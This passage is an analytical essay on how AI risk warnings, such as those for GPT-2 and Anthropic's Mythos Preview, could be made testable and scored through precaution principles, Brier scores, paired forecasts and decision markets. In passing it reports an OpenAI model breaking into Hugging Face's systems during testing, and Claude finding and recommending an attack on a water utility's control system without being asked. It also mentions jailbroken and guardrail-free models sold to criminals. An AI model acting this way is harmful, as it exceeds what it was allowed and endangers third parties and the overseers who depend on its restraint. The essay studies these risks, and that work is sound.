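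Defenders often switch from one kind of claim to another. Someone might say that the delay of Mythos Preview kept people safe and, when a critic asks for evidence, reply that the delay was reasonable given what Anthropic knew. That may be true, but it isn't evidence that the delay kept anyone safe. Another defender might cite the later misuse of language models to show that OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-2. The misuse supports OpenAI's forecast about such systems, but it doesn't justify a delay that ended years before most of the misuse began. A third might defend a 10% estimate until dozens of uneventful releases made it implausible, and then say that even 1% would have justified withholding. With the figures used earlier, the threshold was 5%.

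Critics make the same mistake when they treat an uneventful release as proof that the decision to withhold was foolish. Marcus's observation that the world had not ended is evidence about the probability of disaster. His claim that the warning was hype is about Anthropic's motives, and he needs other evidence for it.

### Whether precaution forbids everything

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the best-known argument against using precaution as a decision rule. He considers a strong version of the principle, under which a government must regulate anything that might endanger people or nature, even on speculative evidence and at great expense. He argues that nobody can follow this rule because it forbids every option, including doing nothing.

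Long tests of a new drug protect patients from side effects, but they also keep it from patients it could save. In 2001 the American government was considering a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water. The stricter limit would have cost over $200 million and saved between five and about 110 lives a year. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the cost would close some local water companies and leave people to drink from private wells with even more arsenic. A strong precautionary principle would forbid both the stricter limit and the looser one. Sunstein thinks that people overlook such conflicts because they consider one danger at a time and feel losses more keenly than missed benefits.

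The same problem arises with Mythos Preview. Releasing it might have helped criminals attack software, but withholding it from everyone would have left defenders without a good tool for finding flaws that criminals might find with another model. A rule against any step that could lead to serious cyberattacks would forbid both releasing the model and withholding it from everyone.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher of science Daniel Steel defends a version of the principle that avoids this contradiction. He thinks ignoring poorly supported risks is not enough, because the evidence that a precaution might do harm can be just as strong as the evidence for the threat. He relies instead on proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the plausibility and severity of the threat, and he divides it into two requirements. Consistency means that the version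 of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that meets the consistency requirement.

Suppose Anthropic's rule was to restrict a model when there was good evidence that releasing it could lead to serious attacks. By April, Mythos Preview had written working attacks in the company's tests. It was more speculative that organisations left out of Project Glasswing would suffer attacks within nine weeks that they could have prevented with access. The rule could therefore support restricting access without also supporting the opposite. A critic could dispute this with good evidence that the excluded organisations were in danger.

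Efficiency also limits how long the restriction can last. Once Anthropic had classifiers that reliably blocked help with hacking, it could let the public use the model for other work, giving up much less than it would by keeping everyone out. Withholding the model after that would have broken Steel's rule, so a precaution can fail by a standard that does not depend on whether an attack follows.

The rule applies to laws as well as to developers. A government might require caution before any irreversible step, and that principle is a good reason to delay publishing a model's weights. But Clark, in a passage that Willison quotes, warned that governments seldom give back powers and that "policy is a ratchet". If he is right, the principle meant to justify a permanent power to block releases might also forbid it. A developer's own temporary delay would not have this problem.

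Neil Manson, who reviewed Steel's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that Steel uses words such as "catastrophic" too vaguely. Steel calls the possible effects of climate change catastrophic because many millions of people could suffer severely, but he denies that a carbon tax costing 1% to 3.5% of the world's output would be an economic catastrophe. Manson asks how anyone is supposed to compare the two. Anyone who applies Steel's rule to AI has the same difficulty, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic said how much harm would have outweighed the drawbacks of waiting.

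### Predictions about later systems

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, make the charge of unfalsifiability against a much larger claim. Their *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* responds to a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI, built with anything like current methods, would kill everyone. They accept that nobody should have to produce an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. But they argue that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about superintelligence and none about earlier systems. They also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining new evidence only after it appears.

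Warnings about particular models are easier to test because they concern harms such as spam and cyberattacks, which were familiar before any language model could help with them. Barnett and colleagues consider risks with direct precedents in existing systems the most plausible, so they have less reason to object to a warning about hacking tools than to one about extinction. Their criticism does apply to anyone who answers every uneventful release by saying that the danger will come with the next model.

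A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to Barnett and colleagues' insistence that only empirical evidence counts. Theory can indeed be a good reason to worry. An engineer's calculation that a bridge will collapse under a 40-tonne lorry is not wrong merely because the bridge has held up under cars. But the engineer should also be able to predict how far the bridge will bend under a ten-tonne lorry, and that prediction can be tested. Tests of a model's abilities have a similar use. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview could carry out long attacks, and the AI Security Institute could check this in simulated networks without waiting for a real attack. Such a check supports one step in the argument, but it cannot show how many criminals would use the ability.

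Falsifiability also depends on which theories people are comparing. If two forecasters both expect the current model to be harmless and disagree only about the next one, a quiet year fits both forecasts equally well. It would be unfair to call only one of them unfalsifiable.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that developers can make AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing successive versions and fixing problems as they appear. They say this process made language models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, an essay by one researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects similar reasoning when the experiment might kill everyone: "we aren't obliged by scientific honor to run the experiment anyway." This is a good objection when the risk is extinction, but a much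 weaker one for a hosted model whose worst likely result is a serious but limited attack. Published weights fall between these cases because the developer may survive its mistake but cannot take the weights back.

### Whether scepticism can fail

Supporters of caution can make the same charge against sceptics. A sceptic who says AI is "not dangerous yet" can repeat the claim after every quiet year, and the word "yet" keeps it consistent with any later disaster.

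The first half of this charge is unfair. "Not dangerous yet" predicts a quiet year, so a quiet year means the prediction succeeded. A serious attack that investigators traced to a current model would refute the claim. In that respect, it is easier to refute than an undated warning.

The second half is fairer. A sceptic who never says what would make a model dangerous can say every year that models aren't dangerous yet, much as a defender of caution can keep calling a warning early. Sceptics can also explain away harm by saying that the attackers would have succeeded with older tools, or that an incident during a test doesn't count. After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal testing, one expert asked in Common Dreams what more evidence people needed, "absent a significant real-world incident". A sceptic could reasonably answer that withholding isn't meant to prevent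 this kind of harm, but the incident should still have reduced any doubt that such models can break into real systems on their own.

MIRI's essay compares OpenAI's appeals to uncertainty with a 1954 advertisement in which the tobacco industry questioned the statistics linking smoking to lung cancer. It also cites a 1997 advertisement in which Mobil said science would probably provide more answers about global warming within a decade. The tobacco comparison is too harsh on people who doubted the warnings about GPT-2 and Mythos, because the tobacco industry was disputing evidence about people who were already dying. But the advertisements show how a company can use doubt to put off a decision indefinitely.

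Brundage was objecting to this kind of delay when he complained that OpenAI wanted overwhelming evidence before acting. In a post that Nolan quotes, he summed up the attitude as "otherwise, just keep shipping". Sunstein is hostile to strong versions of the precautionary principle, but he would agree with Brundage about the standard of proof. He accepts weak versions, which say only that a lack of certainty is no excuse for inaction, and thinks they are useful against companies that demand unambiguous evidence of harm. He cites a poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans opposed any costly step against global warming until people were sure it was a problem.

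On the earlier figures, delay cost $50 million and prevented half of a possible $2 billion loss. If the probability of harm were 50%, the expected cost would be $1 billion for immediate release and $550 million for delay. A developer who insisted on 95% certainty of harm before waiting would release the model anyway, at an expected cost $450 million higher than waiting.

The opposite standard is no better for ordinary models. The MIRI essay argues that a company that thinks its technology might cause human extinction must demonstrate that it won't. OpenAI could never have demonstrated that nobody would misuse GPT-2, so a similar requirement would have kept the model unpublished forever. Brundage wanted only for OpenAI to be able to act on a moderate probability of harm, which allows release once that probability falls or the drawbacks of waiting become too great.

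### What each side would have to concede

People who say the GPT-2 warning was early should concede that the delay probably did little to protect anyone directly. They can still defend the delay as practice or as a reasonable choice.

People who credit Fable 5's safeguards for the quiet since July should drop that claim if Anthropic's logs show that hardly any capable attackers tried to get past them. If the logs show many such attempts, and the blocked attackers went on to do damage with other tools, critics should concede that the safeguards probably did some good. Both sides could settle this if Anthropic published the figures. Critics should concede now that the quiet is very weak evidence about an unrestricted Mythos Preview.

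The larger forecast will take longer to test. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, people use it widely for two years, and attacks grow no faster than before. Anthropic's defenders should then concede that Anthropic overestimated the danger, unless they can show that a specific change in defences kept attacks down. If attacks instead rise sharply and investigators trace many of them to the model, the people who called the warning hype should concede that the danger was real, though they could still argue that Anthropic's nine-week delay made no difference to the danger.

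Whether a decision was reasonable depends on evidence from the time. If internal records showed that Anthropic's staff had estimated a probability of harm far too low to justify waiting, the company's defenders should stop calling the decision a reasonable gamble, even if a disaster had since happened.

Some sceptics have given conditions that other people can check. Newport said he would discount companies' claims until somebody independently verified them, and the AI Security Institute's tests provide some of that verification. Marcus objected that Anthropic had tested Mythos Preview with sandboxing turned off. If the model succeeded in the same attacks with sandboxing turned on, he should withdraw that objection, even if no criminal had yet carried out such an attack.

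## What a warning must state before it can be scored

In July 2026 the security company ThreatDown warned businesses in *Cybercrime in the age of AI* that models as good at hacking as Mythos were likely to reach criminal marketplaces within six months. By the end of January 2027, anyone who knows those marketplaces will be able to look for such a model. Neither OpenAI's 2019 announcement nor Anthropic's in April 2026 had included a prediction with a deadline.

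They may still disagree about what they find. ThreatDown elsewhere gave the date as "by the end of the year" and as perhaps "as little as a few months". "Likely" could mean a 55% chance or a 95% chance. According to ThreatDown, most criminal AI tools are ordinary commercial models with a jailbreak or a new label. If a criminal shop offered jailbroken access to Fable 5, ThreatDown could count that as a success, and a critic could reply that Fable 5 still had most of its safeguards. The company also sells protection against the attacks it predicts, so it should not judge whether its prediction came true. The prediction is about what criminals can buy, so it could come true without anyone suffering an attack.

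### Nine things to write down

A warning can be scored only if it states an event, a probability, a deadline, conditions and a way to decide whether the event happened. A warning about an AI model needs nine pieces of information to cover these.

| What the warning should state | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The capability that makes the model dangerous | Nobody can test for it or tell which later models the warning covers |
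| The actor who would misuse it | Critics refute a warning about spies by showing that amateurs did nothing |
| The harm and its size | A trivial incident can confirm the warning |
| The probability | Nobody can show that the developer overestimated the danger |
| The deadline | The warning can always be "early" |
| The release conditions | People test the warning on a different kind of release |
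| The baseline, or the harm to expect without the model | Harm that was already growing looks like the model's doing |
| The rule for attributing harm | Each side counts the incidents that suit it |
| The judge | The developer marks its own work |

The capability is the easiest part of a warning to state precisely, because people can test for it before any harm occurs. Anthropic's concern in April about skills like those of Mythos Preview was vague. The AI Security Institute's simulated takeover of a company network is a much more precise standard. ThreatDown describes it as a 32-step attack that would take human professionals about 20 hours. If a warning applied to any model that passes this test, as Mythos Preview did, there would be little dispute about which models it covered.

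Attribution is much harder to specify. ThreatDown describes an attacker who knew nothing about industrial control systems but used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government organisations in early 2026. Inside the network of a water utility in Monterrey, Claude identified a control system and recommended attacking it, although nobody had asked it to look for one. The attempt to breach that system failed, so people would disagree about whether the case confirms that AI helps people attack infrastructure. A warning could settle this in advance by counting only attacks that interrupt a service and by stating how to attribute an attack that used two companies' models.

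A rule that counts an attack only with proof of which model the attacker used would make a quiet result almost certain. ThreatDown found 6,644 models on Hugging Face whose publishers advertised them as free of guardrails. When a criminal runs one of these at home, no company has a record of it, so hardly any attack with an open-weight model would ever count. It would be fairer to ask named investigators which explanation of an attack they think is more probable, though they would sometimes be wrong.

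The baseline matters because AI-assisted hacking was already getting worse before the public could use any Mythos-class model, as Anthropic's study of banned accounts found. Anyone who predicted "more serious attacks" in April was partly predicting that an existing trend would continue.

A probability is of little use unless its conditions are stated. In the comments on StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader recalled that Dario Amodei had repeatedly put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 15% to 25%. Another guessed that Amodei would say less than 1% if Anthropic were the first to build superintelligent AI. Both readers could be right, because the first figure did not specify who would build it first.

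### Three ways for a forecast to be good

In *What is a good forecast* (1993), the meteorologist Allan Murphy argued that people meant different things when they called a forecast good: consistency, quality or value. Consistency is how closely forecasts match what the forecaster believes, quality is how closely they match what happens, and value is how much they help people make decisions.

Marcus questioned the quality of Anthropic's warning when he observed that the world had not ended. People who suspect that the company exaggerated for publicity question the warning's consistency. Willison judged the warning's value when he called the extra time for defenders a reasonable trade-off.

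Outsiders can seldom check consistency because they see the forecast but not the belief behind it. Brooks and Doswell (1996), who compared weather forecasts with observations, said they could not assess it from their data. An insider could check it more easily. Anthropic has given outside evaluators such as METR "employee-like access" to its models, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). If that access extended to internal risk estimates, the evaluators could compare what staff wrote privately with what the company told the public.

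A forecast's value depends on the decision it informs. With the 5% threshold used earlier, a developer should withhold a model whether the probability of harm is 6% or 30%, so mistaking one for the other would not change its choice, but mistaking 6% for 4% would. A small improvement in accuracy near the threshold can therefore be more valuable than a large one far from it, which can be useless. Murphy accordingly described the relationship between quality and value as nonlinear.

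### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the most common measure of the quality of probability forecasts. For a series of forecasts, it is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and its outcome, which counts as 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

Suppose two forecasters assess the same 20 models. One gives every model a 10% chance of causing harm, and the other gives every model 1%. If one model causes harm, the 10% forecaster is off by 0.1 on nineteen models and by 0.9 on the one that caused harm, for an average squared error of (19 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 20, or 0.05.

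| Harms among 20 models | Score for always saying 10% | Score for always saying 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.098 |

If one forecaster gives each of 20 models a 10% chance of causing harm and another gives each a 1% chance, the 1% forecaster scores better when no model causes harm, the two are almost level when one does, and the 10% forecaster scores better when two do. A single release can't show which forecaster is better. If it causes no harm, the lower forecast always scores better, even if the model was very dangerous and only luck prevented harm. Even with 20 releases, if the true probability is 10%, there is a 39% chance that no more than one model causes harm and the 1% forecaster comes out ahead.

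The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If someone believes that the probability is q but reports p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the reported probability, and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q. A forecaster who believes 10% can expect a score of 0.09 for saying so, 0.098 for saying 1%, and 0.25 for saying 50%. A company that exaggerated for publicity would therefore expect a worse score, though it might accept that in exchange for the headlines.

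Different proper rules can favour different forecasters. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. After one harm among the 20 models, the 10% forecaster has an average penalty of 0.215 and the 1% forecaster 0.240, which reverses the narrow Brier result. The logarithmic rule penalises forecasters more heavily than the Brier rule does when an event they called nearly impossible happens. That seems appropriate for disasters, but the forecasters have to agree on a rule before they know the results.

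Neither rule accounts for the size of the harm. A $2 billion attack and a $2 trillion attack count equally if both exceed the threshold in the warning. A developer worried about both should make a separate forecast for each.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Most public warnings about AI don't include a probability. Weather services sort yes-or-no warnings into four groups, and the same groups can be used for warnings about AI models.

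| | Harm follows | No harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Hit | False alarm |
| No warning | Miss | Correct silence |

Using the table to count how often the forecaster was right can be very misleading. In 1884, as Murphy recounts, Sergeant Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of experimental tornado forecasts. Finley had 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado, so he was right 96.6% of the time. The geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time.

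An AI company that never issued a warning would have a similarly impressive record, since most releases are harmless. The share of harms that followed a warning (28 of 51 for Finley) and the share of warnings that were false alarms (72 of 100) are more informative.

Even these figures don't reflect how confident the forecaster was. Glahn (2004) criticises a popular method based on hit rates and false-alarm rates because it does not account for calibration, meaning whether events that a forecaster calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Two developers who warn about the same models, one at 15% and the other at 90%, will have identical tables.

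The table also assumes that the warning does not affect the event. A tornado warning sends people to shelter but does not change the tornado. A developer that warns about its own model usually also withholds it, which changes whether the harm can occur. Mythos Preview does not fit any of the four boxes, because Anthropic warned about an unrestricted release that did not happen, and no harm followed.

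### Forecasting with and without the precaution

The simplest way to deal with this is a conditional forecast, such as "if Anthropic releases the model without safeguards, there is a 15% chance of a major attack". If Anthropic never does so, the forecast is not scored. This is fair to the forecaster, but the most persuasive warnings are never tested. Someone who regularly talks developers out of releasing models could exaggerate for years without a recorded mistake.

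A paired forecast gives the probability of the same harm twice, once with the precaution and once without it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) is a good example. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. It then asked how their estimates would change if large language models (LLMs) reached certain levels of skill and if companies and governments took certain precautions.

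| Condition | Median expert's probability for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of genetic material orders | 0.4% |

The last two rows imply that the precautions would remove about two thirds of the risk. This fraction is an estimate of r in the cost-loss formula, but only a rough one for developers, because compulsory screening depends on governments and the companies that make genetic material to order.

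Events will test only one forecast in each pair, and very slowly. By the rule of three, it would take about 200 years without such an epidemic to rule out a yearly probability of 1.5%. Paired forecasts are useful mainly because the forecaster has to state how much difference they expect the precaution to make. Critics can then dispute that claim without waiting for an epidemic.

The institute got a much faster answer about the pace of AI. Most participants thought that AI would not match the top virologists on the test until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. This finding is a reason to be cautious about the participants' other numbers. It also met the condition for the experts' higher estimate for 2028, so the relevant figure became 1.5%.

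Developers could make more of these forecasts about intermediate signs, events that should lead up to the harm. Amodei came close in May 2026. According to ThreatDown, he said Chinese models comparable to Mythos would probably be broadly available in 6 to 12 months. That gives a window from November 2026 to May 2027, though he would need to say how good a model must be to count as comparable. Such a forecast can show whether someone understands how quickly dangerous skills spread, but it cannot show how much damage criminals will do with them, which is what Anthropic and its critics disagree about most.

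A developer that wants to use somebody else's model as a stand-in for its own should choose the criteria beforehand. In February 2019, OpenAI could have said that any downloadable model would count if it beat OpenAI's 774-million-parameter version on most of a list of tests. That rule would have included the Brown students' OpenGPT-2 and excluded Leahy's much weaker copy. Each side would then have had less freedom to pick the replica that supported its argument.

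### Testing a withheld model in a trial

A controlled study can go further, because researchers can give a restricted model to a small group without releasing it. Active Site, a non-profit, ran a trial with 153 beginners to test whether language models helped them with laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them either the internet alone or the internet and several models from the summer of 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

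Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, collected forecasts before the trial's results came out. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with AI to complete all three core tasks within eight weeks. Only 6.6% and 5.2% did, or about five people and four. The trial found no benefit from the models, although with so few successes it could have missed a modest one. People with a record of accurate forecasting came closer than virologists, who expected 40% of the AI group to succeed, but the samples were too small to show which group forecasts better.

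The forecasters also estimated the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. After seeing the trial's results, 26 of the 65 who answered a second survey lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a future trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, their median estimate would be 0.7%. A developer that published estimates like these would tell its critics in advance which results should change its mind.

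Anthropic could run a similar trial with Mythos 5. It could give half of a group of inexperienced hackers the unrestricted model and the other half an older one, then count how many in each half took over a simulated network. This would test the April warning much better than another quiet year with Fable 5 would. It would not measure how many criminals want to carry out such attacks or how well real defenders would respond. The results would also go out of date quickly, since a trial of models from the summer of 2025 is weak evidence about models from late 2026.

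### Decision markets

Economists and computer scientists have also looked for ways to reward honest forecasts about options that nobody chooses. Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the results of each option before someone picks the one with the best forecast. Traders get their money back on the options not chosen, which creates a problem.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who wants to hire whichever of two programmers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives programmer A a 60% chance and programmer B an 80% chance. One trader believes that A's chance is 70% and that the market is right about B. The trader can profit only by correcting A's figure, and only if the manager hires A. The trader therefore has an incentive to pretend that B is incompetent and push B's figure below 70%.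 The manager then hires A, the worse programmer, and the trader collects the profit.

A market on AI releases would have the same weakness. A trader who knew a lot about how criminals would use a new model could profit from that knowledge only if the developer released the model, so the trader would have a reason to make withholding look worse than it was.

The paper's solution is to leave part of the decision to chance and divide each score by the probability of the chosen option. Suppose a developer holds a lottery with a 95% chance of withholding the model and a 5% chance of releasing it. If the lottery picks release, the developer multiplies the scores for forecasts about release by 20. On average, traders then earn as much from a good forecast about release as from an equally good one about withholding, so they have no reason to influence the odds. Chen and colleagues prove that honest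 forecasting is the single best strategy only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Making an option less likely also increases the amount the developer might have to pay. If an option with a 0.1% chance were picked, the developer would have to multiply the scores by 1,000.

A developer who thinks that releasing a model could cut off a city's power cannot responsibly release it one time in twenty to give its forecasters an incentive to be honest. The proof also assumes that traders do not care which option is chosen, but AI companies' employees and shareholders clearly do.

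Lotteries are easier to defend for smaller decisions. Anthropic could not scan every open-source project at once, so it could have drawn lots to decide which to scan first. If attackers later did more damage through the projects scanned last, the difference would show how much the early repairs had helped. But the experiment would need very many projects, because attackers had used so few of the flaws Anthropic found.

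### What a company's risk report states

Anthropic published a 60-page risk report, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the day it announced Mythos Preview. The report assesses the risk that the model might do serious harm through its own actions, and does not cover deliberate misuse by criminals. It rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models."

The report meets some of the requirements for a scoreable warning. It describes six ways the model could cause harm and distinguishes the risk Anthropic adds from the industry-wide risk, which amounts to stating a baseline. Its example of scale is a rise of at least 50% in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. But it grades the reasons for reassurance as "weak" or "moderate" and does not convert them into an overall probability. This is one company's report on one model, so it does not show what other developers do.

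People who agree that a risk is "very low" can still disagree widely about its size. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of forecasters put the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. Many people would call both figures very low, but one is 200 times the other. If the harm were large enough, a developer might reasonably release a model at the lower figure and withhold it at the higher one.

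### The GPT-2 and Mythos warnings rewritten

OpenAI and Anthropic could have stated their warnings in a form that people could score. All the probabilities, thresholds and future deadlines in the rewritten warnings below are illustrative, and neither company has endorsed them. OpenAI might have written this in February 2019:

> If we publish the full GPT-2 model today, there is a 10% chance that within a year a government or political group will use it to run at least 1,000 fake accounts. If we release it in steps over nine months, the chance is 4% in the year after the last step. We expect about five campaigns of that size with text written by people, which do not count. A campaign counts if the platform's investigators think that GPT-2 or a retrained copy probably wrote most of its text. Three outside researchers, whom we name today, will settle disputes.

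OpenAI chose to release the model in steps, so the 10% forecast would have lapsed. The 4% forecast would have run until November 2020 and, on the public record, resolved as "no", giving OpenAI a Brier score of 0.0016. A critic who had said 0.1% would have scored slightly better, but that difference would mean very little after one case.

OpenAI could have learned more from a forecast about an intermediate sign, such as a 50% chance that, within two years, readers would find GPT-2's news stories as credible as real ones. Readers in the Cornell study did so within months, but the researchers had picked the stories by hand. OpenAI would have needed to specify in the forecast whether hand-picked stories counted.

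Anthropic's April warning needs more conditions, because the company was worried about other developers' models as well as its own:

> If we give the public Mythos Preview without safeguards today, 7 April 2026, there is a 15% chance that within a year criminals or a hostile state will use it in an attack that costs at least $1 billion. If we wait until we can block most of its help with hacking, the chance is 3%. If no model this capable were public, we would put the chance of an AI-assisted attack of that size at 2%. There is a 60% chance that by 31 December somebody will publish the weights of a model that passes the AI Security Institute's 32-step test. An attack counts if two of three named investigators, with access to our logs, conclude that it would probably have failed without the model.

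The 15% forecast has lapsed, the 60% forecast would be due at the end of December, and the 3% forecast in April 2027. The 15% and 3% figures together imply that safeguards remove four fifths of the danger. Someone who thought the April announcement was hype could have answered 3% for both kinds of release. The two sides would then have known that they disagreed about what the unrestricted model would add, and a trial could have tested part of that disagreement.

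### The pause of November 2026

A decision can be treated the same way before anyone knows its outcome. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 30 November, Amodei announced several delays. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require." Anthropic had also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. According to the paragraph that StanislavKrym reproduces, that delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and no safety incident had prompted it.

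News reports conflated these decisions. Johnson described a six-week delay to a model's public release. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, correctly said the six weeks applied to training, but the headline was about a release. The pause on releases has no end date. Anyone who checks in January whether six weeks was long enough to make new models safe for the public will be using a deadline that Anthropic set for training.

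Amodei gave a reason for the release pause and a condition for ending it, but he did not say what standard the classifiers had to reach. Anthropic can therefore end the pause whenever it likes and say that the condition has been met. One LessWrong reader asked whether outsiders had any way of knowing that the training delay was real and not a normal gap between projects. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, which is another reason for outsiders to want something they can check. Again with illustrative numbers, Anthropic could write:

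> If we release our next frontier model to the public with the classifiers we had on 30 November 2026, there is a 12% chance that within six months criminals will get past them and do at least $100 million of damage. With classifiers that meet our new standard, the chance is 2%. Damage that criminals could have done with models already on sale does not count. We meet the new standard if five outside teams, each working for 500 hours, fail to find a universal jailbreak. There is a 70% chance that we will meet it by 31 March 2027. The AI Security Institute will decide whether we have met it, and a panel that we name today will decide which attacks count.

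Part of this comparison is easier to observe than in the earlier cases, because Anthropic can keep the old classifiers and ask the same testers to attack both versions. If the testers got past the old version 40 times and the new one twice, that would be good evidence that the pause had improved the safeguards, even if no criminal ever tried to get past them. The forecast about the standard would also be scored by April, at 0.09 if Anthropic met the standard in time and 0.49 if it did not.

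### Whether precise warnings do harm

A figure such as 12% is a guess, though it looks like a measurement. The forecasters in the Active Site study expected about five times as many people to succeed with AI as actually did, so developers' first estimates will probably be poor. But a developer that writes "could be severe" is also guessing, and nobody can use the result to correct that guess. The developer can avoid false precision by giving a range as well as a best estimate. If withholding is worthwhile above 5% and the range runs from 1% to 20%, readers learn that the developer does not know whether it should wait, which they could not learn from a word like "severe".

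A detailed warning could also help attackers. OpenAI thought that press coverage had drawn amateurs to the idea of misusing GPT-2, and an exact account of what a model can do to a power station would be far more dangerous. Usually, though, a forecaster can name the harm without explaining the method. "An attack that costs at least $1 billion" would not help a criminal. When the details matter, a partial solution is to limit who sees them. Anthropic removed some passages from its risk report because they could help people misuse AI, but made them available to its technical staff and promised to show them to some outside reviewers.

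A developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of the full warning, a short code computed from the text. When the developer later published the warning, anyone could recompute the code and confirm that the text was unchanged. Defenders can't use the warning until they can read it, so a hash can supplement a public warning but not replace it.

Legal exposure is a harder problem. If a company writes that a release has a 3% chance of causing a $1 billion attack, goes ahead, and the attack happens, the victims' lawyers will quote the document. Investors might sue too, now that Anthropic is a listed company. Vague language doesn't fully protect the company, because "could be severe" also shows that it knew about the danger, but a number is easier to use against it. Company lawyers would have a reason to push the number down. The published forecast would then be easy to score, but it would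 no longer be what the staff believed, so it would fail Murphy's test of consistency.

Outside forecasters could reduce the problem by producing the estimates themselves, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for biology, but they would need access to the unreleased model. Legislators could also require every developer to publish a probability, so that an honest company would not stand out. Amodei's essay already calls for mandatory risk assessments. A law requiring published probabilities would probably need to protect forecasts made in good faith, or it would give every company the same reason to understate the danger.
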